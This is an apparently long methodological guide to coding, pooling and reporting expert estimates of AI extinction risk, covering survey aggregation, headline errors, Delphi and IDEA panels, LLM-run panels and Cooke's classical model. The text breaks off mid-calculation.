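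Newer models do better at coding text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three people code 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The recent models agreed with the people about as often as the people agreed with one another, and the models tended to disagree on the same texts as the people did. Clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among people and between people and models. The three human coders, who also wrote the paper, chose not to practice together and worked mostly from codebooks that a model had drafted from the original articles. Both choices may have lowered human agreement, making it easier for the models to match, but the findings also held for three studies with detailed original codebooks.

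Agreement with people may be the wrong test of a model's coding. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) compared how five models and three trained people applied a 72-item codebook to teachers' messages to an AI system. Overlap, the number of codes two coders shared divided by the number either had used, averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models. Yet an education expert who compared pairs of codings without knowing their source preferred the human one 51.5 percent of the time and the model's 48.5 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. For some codes, the expert rejected the reading that the people shared. This was a single expert's judgment, but it shows that a model can disagree with human coders without being wrong.

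*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) describes a study of medical education transcripts in which a model confused hypothetical events with ones that people had experienced. This weakness is especially relevant to AI catastrophe because much of what experts say about extinction is hypothetical. "If someone built a superintelligence with today's methods, it would kill everyone" is a conditional claim, and a coder who misses the "if" will record a prediction of extinction. The same study found 96 percent agreement between the model and people using a fixed codebook, but an average kappa of 0.71. When a model had to invent its own categories, only 31 percent matched the human ones.

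*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) cites evidence that giving a model the full text of the codebook's rules, and not just the category names, materially changes the validity of its codes. If errors persist, *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends checking whether the model broke a clear rule, the rule was unclear, or the human code was wrong. In both of its test cases, targeted revisions to the codebook reduced errors on new texts.

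For a collection of a few hundred expert statements, two people can do all the coding, and a model is most useful as an extra coder that may catch their mistakes. For larger collections, people should code a random sample before looking at the model's answers. Baumann and colleagues found false positives about 10 percent of the time when researchers used 100 human codes alone, and 30 to 40 percent of the time when they mixed human and model codes without a statistical correction. But such a small sample will miss many real differences. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models and having people review the texts the models disagree on. People should also check some of the texts the models agree on, because models can make the same mistake.

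Even when the speaker's name is hidden, a model may have learned from its training data who said a famous quotation. An analyst can test whether the speaker's identity affects the code by attributing the same obscure remark to Hinton in one run and to LeCun in another, and comparing the results.

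## Combining the answers and reporting the result

Suppose five experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.01, 1, 5, 20 and 90 percent. An editor who wants a single figure could truthfully print 4, 5 or 23 percent, depending on how she combines the answers.

The median is 5 percent, because two experts gave lower answers and two gave higher ones. The arithmetic mean is 23.2 percent, and the expert who answered 90 percent contributes 18 of those percentage points.

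The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20 percent becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The analyst multiplies the odds of all n experts, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

p = G / (1 + G)

The five experts' odds are about 0.0001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9. Their product is about 0.00000012, and the fifth root of that is 0.0413. Odds of 0.0413 correspond to a probability of 4.0 percent.

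Changing one extreme answer shows how differently the three methods behave.

| Method | Original answers | Lowest falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | Highest rises from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 23.2% | 23.2% | 25.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

If any expert gives a probability of exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other answers, so analysts who use it have to drop or replace the zeros.

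The choice between the mean and the geometric mean of odds matters much less when the probabilities are moderate. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) uses the example of a meteorologist whose hurricane models give 10, 25 and 70 percent. The mean is 35 percent, and the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 31 percent.

### When each method is defensible

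The median is the natural choice for describing what a group believes. A few careless or extreme answers can't move it far, and it doesn't require any theory about who is right. But the medians for a full set of possible outcomes may not add up to 100 percent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes three experts and three possible outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50 percent to a different outcome and 25 percent to each of the others. The median for every outcome is 25 percent, so the medians add up to 75 percent. The geometric means of odds, converted back to probabilities, add up to about 97 percent, and the arithmetic means of the probabilities add up to 100.

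One AI Impacts question asked people to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, reports that the 2022 respondents gave an average of 17 percent to "on balance bad" outcomes and 14 percent to "extremely bad" ones. Because these are means rather than medians, she can add them and say that the researchers, on average, gave a 31 percent chance to AI making the world markedly worse.

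The arithmetic mean is exactly right when one of the experts has the correct probability and nobody knows which. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the English city or the American one. If the probability of a yes is 30 percent for one city and 80 percent for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55 percent.

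The mean also prevents one very confident expert from cancelling a warning that most people would want to hear. If one engineer gives a bridge a 10 percent chance of collapsing and another gives it a one-in-a-billion chance, the mean is 5 percent and the geometric mean of odds is about 0.001 percent.

A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* objected with a lottery example. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth person says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Another commenter replied with a case where the tenth person is right. Ten people are asked how likely they are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth says 1 in 10, having looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the Covid virus. The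 numbers are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the numbers can be right in both.

The geometric mean does best when extreme answers tend to come from people with better evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it as a method that "takes experts seriously when they assign low probabilities". One reader tested this by simulating well-calibrated experts who watched the same evidence unfold but stopped at different times. Those who watched longest tended to give the most extreme forecasts, and the geometric mean outperformed the arithmetic mean.

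Taking the geometric mean of experts' odds can also correct for overconfidence. Suppose two experts start from even odds, and each has separate evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1. Together, the evidence justifies 16 to 1. If both experts exaggerate and say 16 to 1, the geometric mean of their odds is 16 to 1, which is correct. Tammet and colleagues show that the geometric mean is correct whenever both experts treat their evidence as twice as strong as it is, measured on a logarithmic scale.

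The geometric mean has a slightly better record on ordinary forecasts. On about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, its average Brier score was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean (lower is better). Giving recent forecasts more weight improved all three scores by more than switching methods did. Analysts can also weight experts by their accuracy on questions with known answers. But these results come from resolved questions, which rarely involve probabilities as small as one in a million.

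For extinction risk from AI, the choice between the two means depends on whether the people with very low estimates know something the others don't, or the reverse, which is much of what the experts disagree about. An analyst reporting opinion can give the median and the spread, but one who claims to estimate the risk itself should give the results of several methods and explain why she prefers one.

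### Wide spreads and separate clusters

In the XPT, the choice of method for combining forecasts changes the result about twentyfold. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the anonymised forecasts in *xpt-lib*, including 163 forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 from experts and superforecasters. Excluding seven forecasts of exactly zero, the 5th percentile is 0.94 in a million and the 95th percentile is 37 percent, almost 400,000 times as high. Including the zeros would lower the 5th percentile further.

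Converting the same 156 non-zero forecasts to a constant yearly risk gives a mean of 0.12 percent a year, a median of 0.013 percent and a geometric mean of 0.0055 percent. A newspaper could report any of these as "the experts' estimate", though the highest is 22 times the lowest.

Pooling also makes the result depend on how many people from each group take part. The superforecasters gave much lower estimates than the AI experts, so inviting more superforecasters would lower the combined median even if nobody changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this by reporting separate medians for experts and superforecasters.

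A single number describes opinion poorly when the answers form two clusters. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The mean of these figures is about 10 percent and their geometric mean of odds is 1.7 percent, but neither is close to either group's estimate. If the two groups' answers didn't overlap, the median of all 22 people would be unstable, because adding one sceptic would move it to the highest answer among the sceptics.

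The pooled figure could also mislead someone making a decision. A government that would act on a 5 percent risk would act on the mean and not on the geometric mean. It would be better off knowing that two groups disagree by a factor of more than 150. (The researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly, so this gap doesn't show that AI experts in general fall into two camps.)

### Experts who share the same evidence

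Two researchers who both say 5 percent may provide much more evidence than one, or no more at all. Suppose each began at 1 percent and moved to 5 percent after reading something. If they read the same paper, someone who trusts their judgment should also say 5 percent. If they found separate, independent evidence, each piece multiplied the odds by about 5.2, and both pieces together imply 22 percent. The formula, which Tammet and colleagues derive for a shared starting probability π, is

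combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π

No average of 5 and 5 can be 22, so all three methods would miss this. The opposite mistake, counting the same evidence more than once, is probably more common with AI catastrophe, because many experts have read the same few books and papers and have talked to one another. A tenth person who repeats an argument that the other nine already accept doesn't make it stronger.

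Grace and colleagues point out that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate even when the individual predictions aren't. This works because errors in opposite directions cancel, but errors that everyone shares do not. If every expert's error is equally large and any two errors have correlation ρ, the mean of n answers is only as accurate as the mean of this many independent answers:

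n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.1 between their forecasts, 1,321 researchers are equivalent to about ten independent forecasters. Surveying a million researchers would not raise that number above ten. Nobody knows the real correlation for extinction forecasts, but it is unlikely to be zero.

This problem affects estimates of the risk, but not estimates of what researchers believe. A large random sample is useful for measuring belief even if everyone in it got their opinion from the same book.

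Sharing arguments doesn't always produce agreement, either. The XPT gave participants common background material, including earlier expert estimates where these existed. Yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either the specialists or the superforecasters. People may rely on the same evidence and still weigh it very differently.

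#### One person counted three times

The same expert can also appear in several sources. Dan Hendrycks signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and has publicly put his p(doom) above 80 percent. Grace and colleagues also thank him by name for taking their survey, along with Yoshua Bengio, whose p(doom) of 20 percent is often quoted. A report that cites the survey, the statement and a few famous estimates may present these overlapping groups of experts as three separate ones.

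One duplicate hardly affects a survey of thousands, but it can greatly change the results from a short list. If the expert who answered 90 percent in the original example is entered three times, the median rises from 5 to 20 percent and the mean from 23 to 42 percent.

Compilers can avoid counting someone twice by giving each person one row and deciding in advance which of that person's statements to use. They can't do this with an anonymous survey because they don't know who gave which answer. Survey results and named quotations should therefore stay in separate tables.

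AI Impacts found a median probability of 5 percent for extremely bad outcomes in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. This is good evidence that opinion in the field has been stable, but the surveys don't independently confirm that the risk is 5 percent, because every round included researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML.

### How headlines go wrong

Many reporting errors come from confusing a share of people with a probability. A median of 5 percent means that the researcher in the middle gives an extremely bad outcome a 5 percent chance. Grace warns against reading it as the share of researchers who expect such an outcome. That share is a separate figure. In 2022, 9 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 50 percent, up from 3 percent in 2016.

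Journalists also mix up the median and the mean. IFLScience reported that the "mean prediction" in the 2023 survey was 5 percent, both with no deadline and within 100 years. Those were the medians. The means were 16.2 percent with no deadline and 14.4 percent within 100 years.

IFLScience also repeated a mistake from the study, which states that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. In the study's chart, those figures include people who answered exactly 10 percent, which matters because so many people choose round numbers. The chart must be right, because the 51.4 percent figure comes from the question about losing control of AI, which had a median answer of 10 percent. If more than half of those respondents had answered above 10 percent, the median would have been above 10 percent too.

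Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* wrongly gives 5 percent, in its opening sentence, as the chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That figure was the median answer to a broader question about AI advances of any kind, not to the separate question about losing control.

#### "Half of researchers"

People discussing the 2022 survey have said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe. One source for this claim is the question about inability to control AI, which had a median answer of 10 percent among 162 respondents. AI Impacts had contacted about 4,270 researchers, and 738 replied.

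Only 162 people answered this question, but AI Impacts assigned its questions at random, so the other respondents hadn't refused to answer it. A sample of 162 is enough to estimate the share among all respondents to within about eight percentage points. When AI Impacts repeated the question with 661 people in 2023, the median was again 10 percent.

Another problem with the claim is that most of the researchers invited never replied, and their views may differ from those of the respondents. "Half" also depends on choosing the wording that produced the higher answer, since the broader question in the same survey had a median of only 5 percent. An accurate version would be "half of the 162 respondents who were asked about losing control of AI gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment".

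#### Eighteen risks reported as one

The MIT-led panel estimated 24 risks separately and gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) turned this into "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI". IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* opens with a "very real risk" of an international catastrophe, though it later mentions the 18 categories.

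The university's sentence is literally true if the experts were consistent, but it is a strange way to describe the results. The panel's mean for dangerous capabilities alone was 21.5 percent, so the mean for at least one catastrophe would have to be at least that high. Readers who take "at least 10 per cent" as the panel's overall estimate will therefore get too low a number. Adding up the 18 risks doesn't give the overall estimate either, because the total exceeds 100 percent.

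Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the overall probability of a catastrophe, so an accurate report would be: "Experts gave each of 18 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance, on average, of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 without new safeguards." The report should also give the panel's definition of a catastrophe.

### Rewriting a headline

Gizmodo's headline is short, as headlines have to be, but comparing it with the survey shows what the article beneath needs to supply.

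| Item | Headline | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Population | "Researchers" | People who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 |
| Response | Missing | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%), of whom 1,321 answered this question |
| Date | Missing | October 2023 |
| Outcome | Human extinction | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Cause | AI | Future AI advances |
| Period and conditions | Missing | None stated |
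| Result | "There's a 5% chance" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Spread | Missing | Middle half of answers spans 19 percentage points |
| Other wordings | Missing | Median 10% for inability to control AI; 5% within 100 years |

A correct version could read as follows.

> AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI was 5% in a 2023 survey
>
> AI Impacts invited about 18,500 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15 percent replied. A randomly chosen 1,321 of them estimated the chance, with no deadline, that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5 percent and the mean was 16 percent. About a quarter answered roughly 20 percent or more. Researchers who did not reply may hold different views.

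The middle half of the answers spans 19 points and includes the median of 5 percent, so the top quarter must start between 19 and 24 percent. Grace and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 23 points, but that is less helpful to readers. Subtracting it from the mean gives a negative probability, because the answers are bunched near zero with a long tail of high ones.

The median answer was 5 percent, and many people answered exactly 5, so it would be accurate to write either "at least half of researchers who replied gave a 5 percent chance or more" or "at least half gave a 5 percent chance or less". The first sounds like a warning and the second like reassurance, which is a good reason to print the median itself.

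## Running a Delphi panel

No formula for combining estimates can help an expert who misread the question or overlooked an important argument. The Delphi method gives experts a chance to correct such mistakes themselves, because they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons before settling on a final estimate. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual procedure:

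1. Each expert reads the same briefing material, then gives an estimate and written reasons without consulting the others.
2. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the answers, including the reasons behind unusual ones.
3. The experts revise their estimates or keep them.
4. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers converge.

The facilitator can stop when the answers converge, after a fixed number of rounds, or when the answers have stopped changing, even if they still differ. It's best to choose the rule in advance, because a facilitator who decides along the way can stop when the answers look right.

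The method is slow and expensive. Three rounds usually take three to four months, and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear power plants needed several hundred experts and took years.

### The IDEA protocol

Written feedback can leave misunderstandings in place, since experts can't ask one another what they meant. A variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues describe it in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Experts first investigate the question and answer it alone. They then discuss their differences with a facilitator, online or in person, but don't have to reach agreement. Each expert then gives a second estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically.

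The discussion reduces anonymity, because people may have to reveal which estimate is theirs to defend it. The second estimate is anonymous, so someone who gave way to a forceful colleague in the meeting can still disagree in private.

When the answer is a quantity, such as the number of ransomware attacks in a year, IDEA asks four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
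3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for the limits first keeps experts from anchoring them to their best guess. The fourth answer, the expert's confidence in the range, makes the ranges comparable, since two experts can give the same range when one is 60 percent sure of it and the other 90 percent.

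For the probability of an event, IDEA drops the fourth question. Hanea and colleagues concede that the limits are then not clearly defined for an event that can happen only once, such as extinction. If someone answers "between 1 and 20 percent, probably 5", no observation could show whether the range contained the right probability. Asking for the limits is still useful because it makes people consider reasons for a higher and a lower answer before they choose one.

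### The MIT-led panel

The estimate of a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities came from a three-round Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues ran the rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The experts considered 24 risks, ranging from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk in their field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The study covered ten kinds of harm.

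| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
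| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and read one another's comments. They also read summaries, at least some of them written by an AI system. They could then revise their answers.

The average chance of catastrophe without new safeguards was at least 10 percent for 18 of the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, plus misalignment.

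| Risk | Experts in this field | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |
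| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |

The intervals show how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not how uncertain the risk itself is. The interval for false information extends below 10 percent, so another sample might not have produced exactly 18 risks above the line. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it.

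#### Who answered

Of the 826 people the team invited by email or through colleagues' nominations, 163 (20 percent) took part. The other 109 of the 272 participants apparently came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks, so nobody can calculate a response rate for them. All but three participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. People who think the subject is overblown are less likely to have spent two years on it or to volunteer for a long survey about it.

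Saeri and colleagues accept that experts who nominate themselves may be more worried than others. They chose specialists over forecasters because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that most forecasters lack. That is a good reason to have specialists rank the risks, but a weaker one for relying on their probability estimates. The team acknowledges that people with a forecasting record might be better calibrated.

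Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, and they may be especially worried about those risks. The 21.5 percent therefore comes from at most 120 people. Environmental harm, one of five risks that stayed above 10 percent with safeguards, had only 34 raters. A headline that attributes either figure to "272 experts" is wrong.

One question went to all the experts, asking them to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8 percent, power centralization by 23.5 percent and dangerous capabilities by 21.6 percent. All three also ranked near the top on severity, so specialists' concern about their own fields can't fully explain the ranking. This comparison doesn't test whether the probabilities are too high.

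#### What counted as a catastrophe

The scale rates a million deaths and a $100 billion loss as equally catastrophic, which equates each death with a $100,000 loss. Its example of a catastrophic infrastructure failure is "multiple countries without power", which would literally include a one-day blackout in two countries.

The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. After six experts tried out the survey while thinking aloud, the team raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This was a sensible use of a pilot, but it left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. Ordinary losses may still reach the new threshold, because the experts were judging harm over five years and anyone who added up the losses would need only $20 billion a year. One panelist thought it would be hard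 to keep the cost of AI discrimination below that amount even with pragmatic safeguards.

The comments between rounds also showed that "harm" was ambiguous. One panelist asked whether it meant all the harm an AI system does or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. The example was a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so they miss out on transplants. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover, they might miss out anyway. Other panelists could read this comment and reconsider their answers, but each still had to choose an interpretation.

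The answer format may also have raised the probabilities. Even with safeguards, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 5 percent for each of the 24 risks. One of these was harm to AI systems themselves, which none of the ten kinds of harm covered, and several experts explained that their ratings of it reflected confusion about the question. Experts who were unsure may have spread their points across all five boxes, which would put 20 percent on catastrophe if they did so evenly, and this may have raised the averages for other risks too. A few very high answers could also have lifted the mean to 5 percent.

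#### Whether the rounds changed anything

Saeri and colleagues report the final answers but not how much they changed between rounds, and none of the supplement's 14 files is devoted to those changes. The supplement's only example of feedback on severity comes from the third round, so the probabilities may have been revised just once. The survey also filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance, which saved a lot of work but made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option. The data are public, so someone could calculate the changes.

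The team didn't apply a consensus rule to the probabilities, and it found that experts still differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were. The 21.5 percent figure is therefore an average of conflicting views, even though a Delphi panel produced it.

A consensus rule did apply to separate ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. At least 90 percent of answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60 percent had to match the median exactly, though the supplement gives the second figure as 50 percent. Experts reached consensus on 81 percent of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The rule may explain part of this difference, because at least half of the answers must match a median at the top of the scale, while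 far fewer may match one in the middle.

#### Comparison with forecasters

Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030 and attribute the gap between those forecasts and their own results to their more lenient definition of catastrophe. They could have measured the definition's effect by asking the same panel one extra question using the tournament's threshold.

They also say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, citing a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. By that standard, forecasts of 2.5 percent and 21.5 percent would agree.

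### Using IDEA to build a risk model

A panel can also estimate the separate steps that lead to harm, leaving a model to combine them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA in this way. For a type of cyberattack, the calculation is roughly

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The analysts first estimate each factor without AI, using past incidents and expert advice. The panel then estimates how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability. The analysts define that ability by the hardest task in a standard test that the system can reliably solve. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware with a system that can solve a particular coding problem but nothing harder. The panel repeats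 this for about five levels of ability. Finally, a computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

Splitting an estimate into four factors makes disagreements easier to locate, but small differences compound when the factors are multiplied. If one expert's estimate for each factor is twice another's, their overall estimates differ by a factor of 16.

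The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), describes nine such models. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one of them, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. A single model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so the team used language models to produce the estimates for the other eight. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

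The team also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad estimates in a model without AI. It falsified three of the twelve probabilities and rewrote the reasons to match, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but there was only one reviewer, and he knew that some values might be false. His corrections were also rough: for one step, where the team had changed its original 50 percent to 85 percent, he suggested 60 percent.

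Researchers have tested the method thoroughly only on cyberattacks, where experts can start from past incidents. Its designers believe it would also work for loss of control, although that risk has no version without AI to serve as a baseline. They expect the method to underestimate total damage when rare events cause most of it, and recommend modelling such events separately. The method therefore cannot yet be used to estimate extinction risk.

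### Replacing the experts with language models

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 specialists, who considered human experts the most valid source of estimates but noted that few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well. Some had doubts about using language models instead, but there was strong interest in testing the idea.

Lorenz and Fritz tested Delphi panels in which a language model played every role, including the facilitator. Each panel had five copies of one model, which they instructed to answer as different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.

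To measure accuracy, the researchers showed the panels how well various AI agents had done on three sets of cybersecurity tasks and asked them to predict the result of an agent that had been left out. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about 5 percentage points on average, while predicting the mean of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But the panelists answered in a single round, without seeing one another's estimates, so the test shows that the models can make this kind of prediction, not whether Delphi feedback helps. The panelists were also overconfident, since the true value fell within their plausible ranges only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

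The comparisons with human experts did use two rounds. In a study of malware development, two human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 points, and GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of them. In the ransomware study, the language models also gave probabilities close to those of Murray and colleagues' human experts, but their estimates of the numbers of attackers and attempts were less close. The models differed most from people on distant forecasts. For the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, both models gave about half the human median, and for 2300 the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

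An ambiguous question caused one mismatch between the AI and human panels. Experts had to estimate the size of a ransom payment from a sheet that listed a typical payment of $550,000 and a 30 percent chance that the victim pays. Most of the AI panelists multiplied the two figures. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified that they wanted the amount paid by victims who do pay, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median. Language models could therefore be a cheap way to find ambiguous questions before experts see them.

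Language models are much less suitable as substitutes for a panel on extinction. Both tested models are well behind the current ones, but a better model wouldn't solve the main problems. Lorenz and Fritz validated their method on quantities they could check or compare with detailed human studies, and it was least reliable for distant and open-ended questions. The published p(doom) lists may also be in a model's training data, in which case its estimate could partly repeat them. Even accurate forecasts from a model aren't evidence of what human experts believe.

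### Accuracy or only agreement?

Language models can also reach agreement without learning much. In the ransomware study, copies of the same model playing different specialists initially differed by 2.4 points on average, and by only 0.5 after feedback. The gap between different models playing the same specialist hardly changed, falling from 4.8 points to 4.4. Someone who saw only one model's panel would have found near-unanimity and missed that another model's panel had settled on different answers. The human experts in that study also moved closer together, with Lorenz and Fritz's measure of their spread falling by about a quarter.

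Hanea and colleagues cite critical reviews which found that convergence in Delphi studies doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Suppose five experts estimate a quantity at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the true value is 35. After seeing the group's mean of 30, each expert moves halfway towards it, which gives 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. The average expert's error falls from 13 to 7, but the mean is still 5 too low, and an analyst could have got the same mean from the first estimates.

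A panel's answer can improve only if the experts learn from one another, so Hanea and colleagues want feedback to include reasons as well as numbers. Their evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Over four years, 150 volunteers, from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, used IDEA to forecast events such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. Most of those who changed their forecasts after discussion became more accurate.

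That result is promising, but the study has two weaknesses. It compares individuals' scores before and after discussion, which can improve even when the group's average does not, as in the example. It also had no control group that answered twice without a discussion, so people may have done better simply because they thought again. Participants who posted more comments and shared more links had better scores, which fits the theory that exchanging information helps, but diligent people may have been better forecasters from the start.

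Discussion also led participants to give narrower ranges, but in the tournament data, how narrow a range was had little relation to how accurate the forecast was. Members of an extinction panel could therefore become more confident after discussion without becoming more accurate.

In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, months of argument barely changed the participants' views. That result may be more informative than a narrow final range of estimates, because it shows that the disagreement wasn't just a misunderstanding.

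A better test would randomly assign AI experts to three groups and ask them questions that resolve within a year. One group would answer twice without feedback, another would see only the other members' numbers between answers, and the third would see both numbers and reasons. Researchers would score each group's average for accuracy. If the third group did best, that would be some reason to trust Delphi's final answers over its first ones on longer-term questions too. In the meantime, organisers can publish the estimates from every round, so that readers can see how much the experts agreed before they saw each other's answers.

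## Weighting experts by tested accuracy: Cooke's classical model

After the last round of a Delphi study, the analyst usually weights every member's estimate equally, even if some members are far better than others at judging their own uncertainty. Saeri and colleagues restricted who could rate each risk in the MIT-led panel, but they relied on the experts' own view of what they knew. In Cooke's classical model, the analyst also asks the experts questions with checkable answers, then gives more weight to the estimates of those who do well.

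Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed the classical model in the 1980s. Analysts have since used it to study nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the long-running volcanic eruption on Montserrat. No published study seems to have applied it to AI catastrophe or any other AI risk.

### From ranges to weights

Target questions are the ones the analyst needs answered and can't look up. Calibration questions come from the same field, but the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For example, in a study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200 (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*).

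Experts aren't expected to know the exact answers, so for each question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th (median) and 95th percentile. She thinks the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of being below these numbers. The three numbers create four intervals. If she judges her uncertainty well, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values will fall in them over many questions.

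An analyst has to distinguish poor judgment from bad luck. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give an example with ten questions. A well-calibrated expert should expect one of the ten true values to fall outside her range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Three or more would fall outside about 7 percent of the time, four or more 1 percent, and five or more 0.2 percent.

The calibration score applies the same reasoning to all four intervals. It is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large:

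C = 1 − F₃(2N × I(s, p))

I(s, p) = Σ s ln(s/p)

N is the number of questions, p gives the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and s gives the observed shares. I(s, p) measures the mismatch between s and p and is zero when they are identical. F₃ is the chi-square distribution function with three degrees of freedom, which describes roughly how large the mismatch gets by chance alone.

Suppose an expert answers 20 questions and the true values fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the four intervals. These are exactly the expected shares, so the mismatch is zero and her score is 1. (Nobody can get a perfect score with fewer than 20 questions, as Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out.) Another expert's true values fall 5, 5, 5 and 5. Each share is 0.25, so

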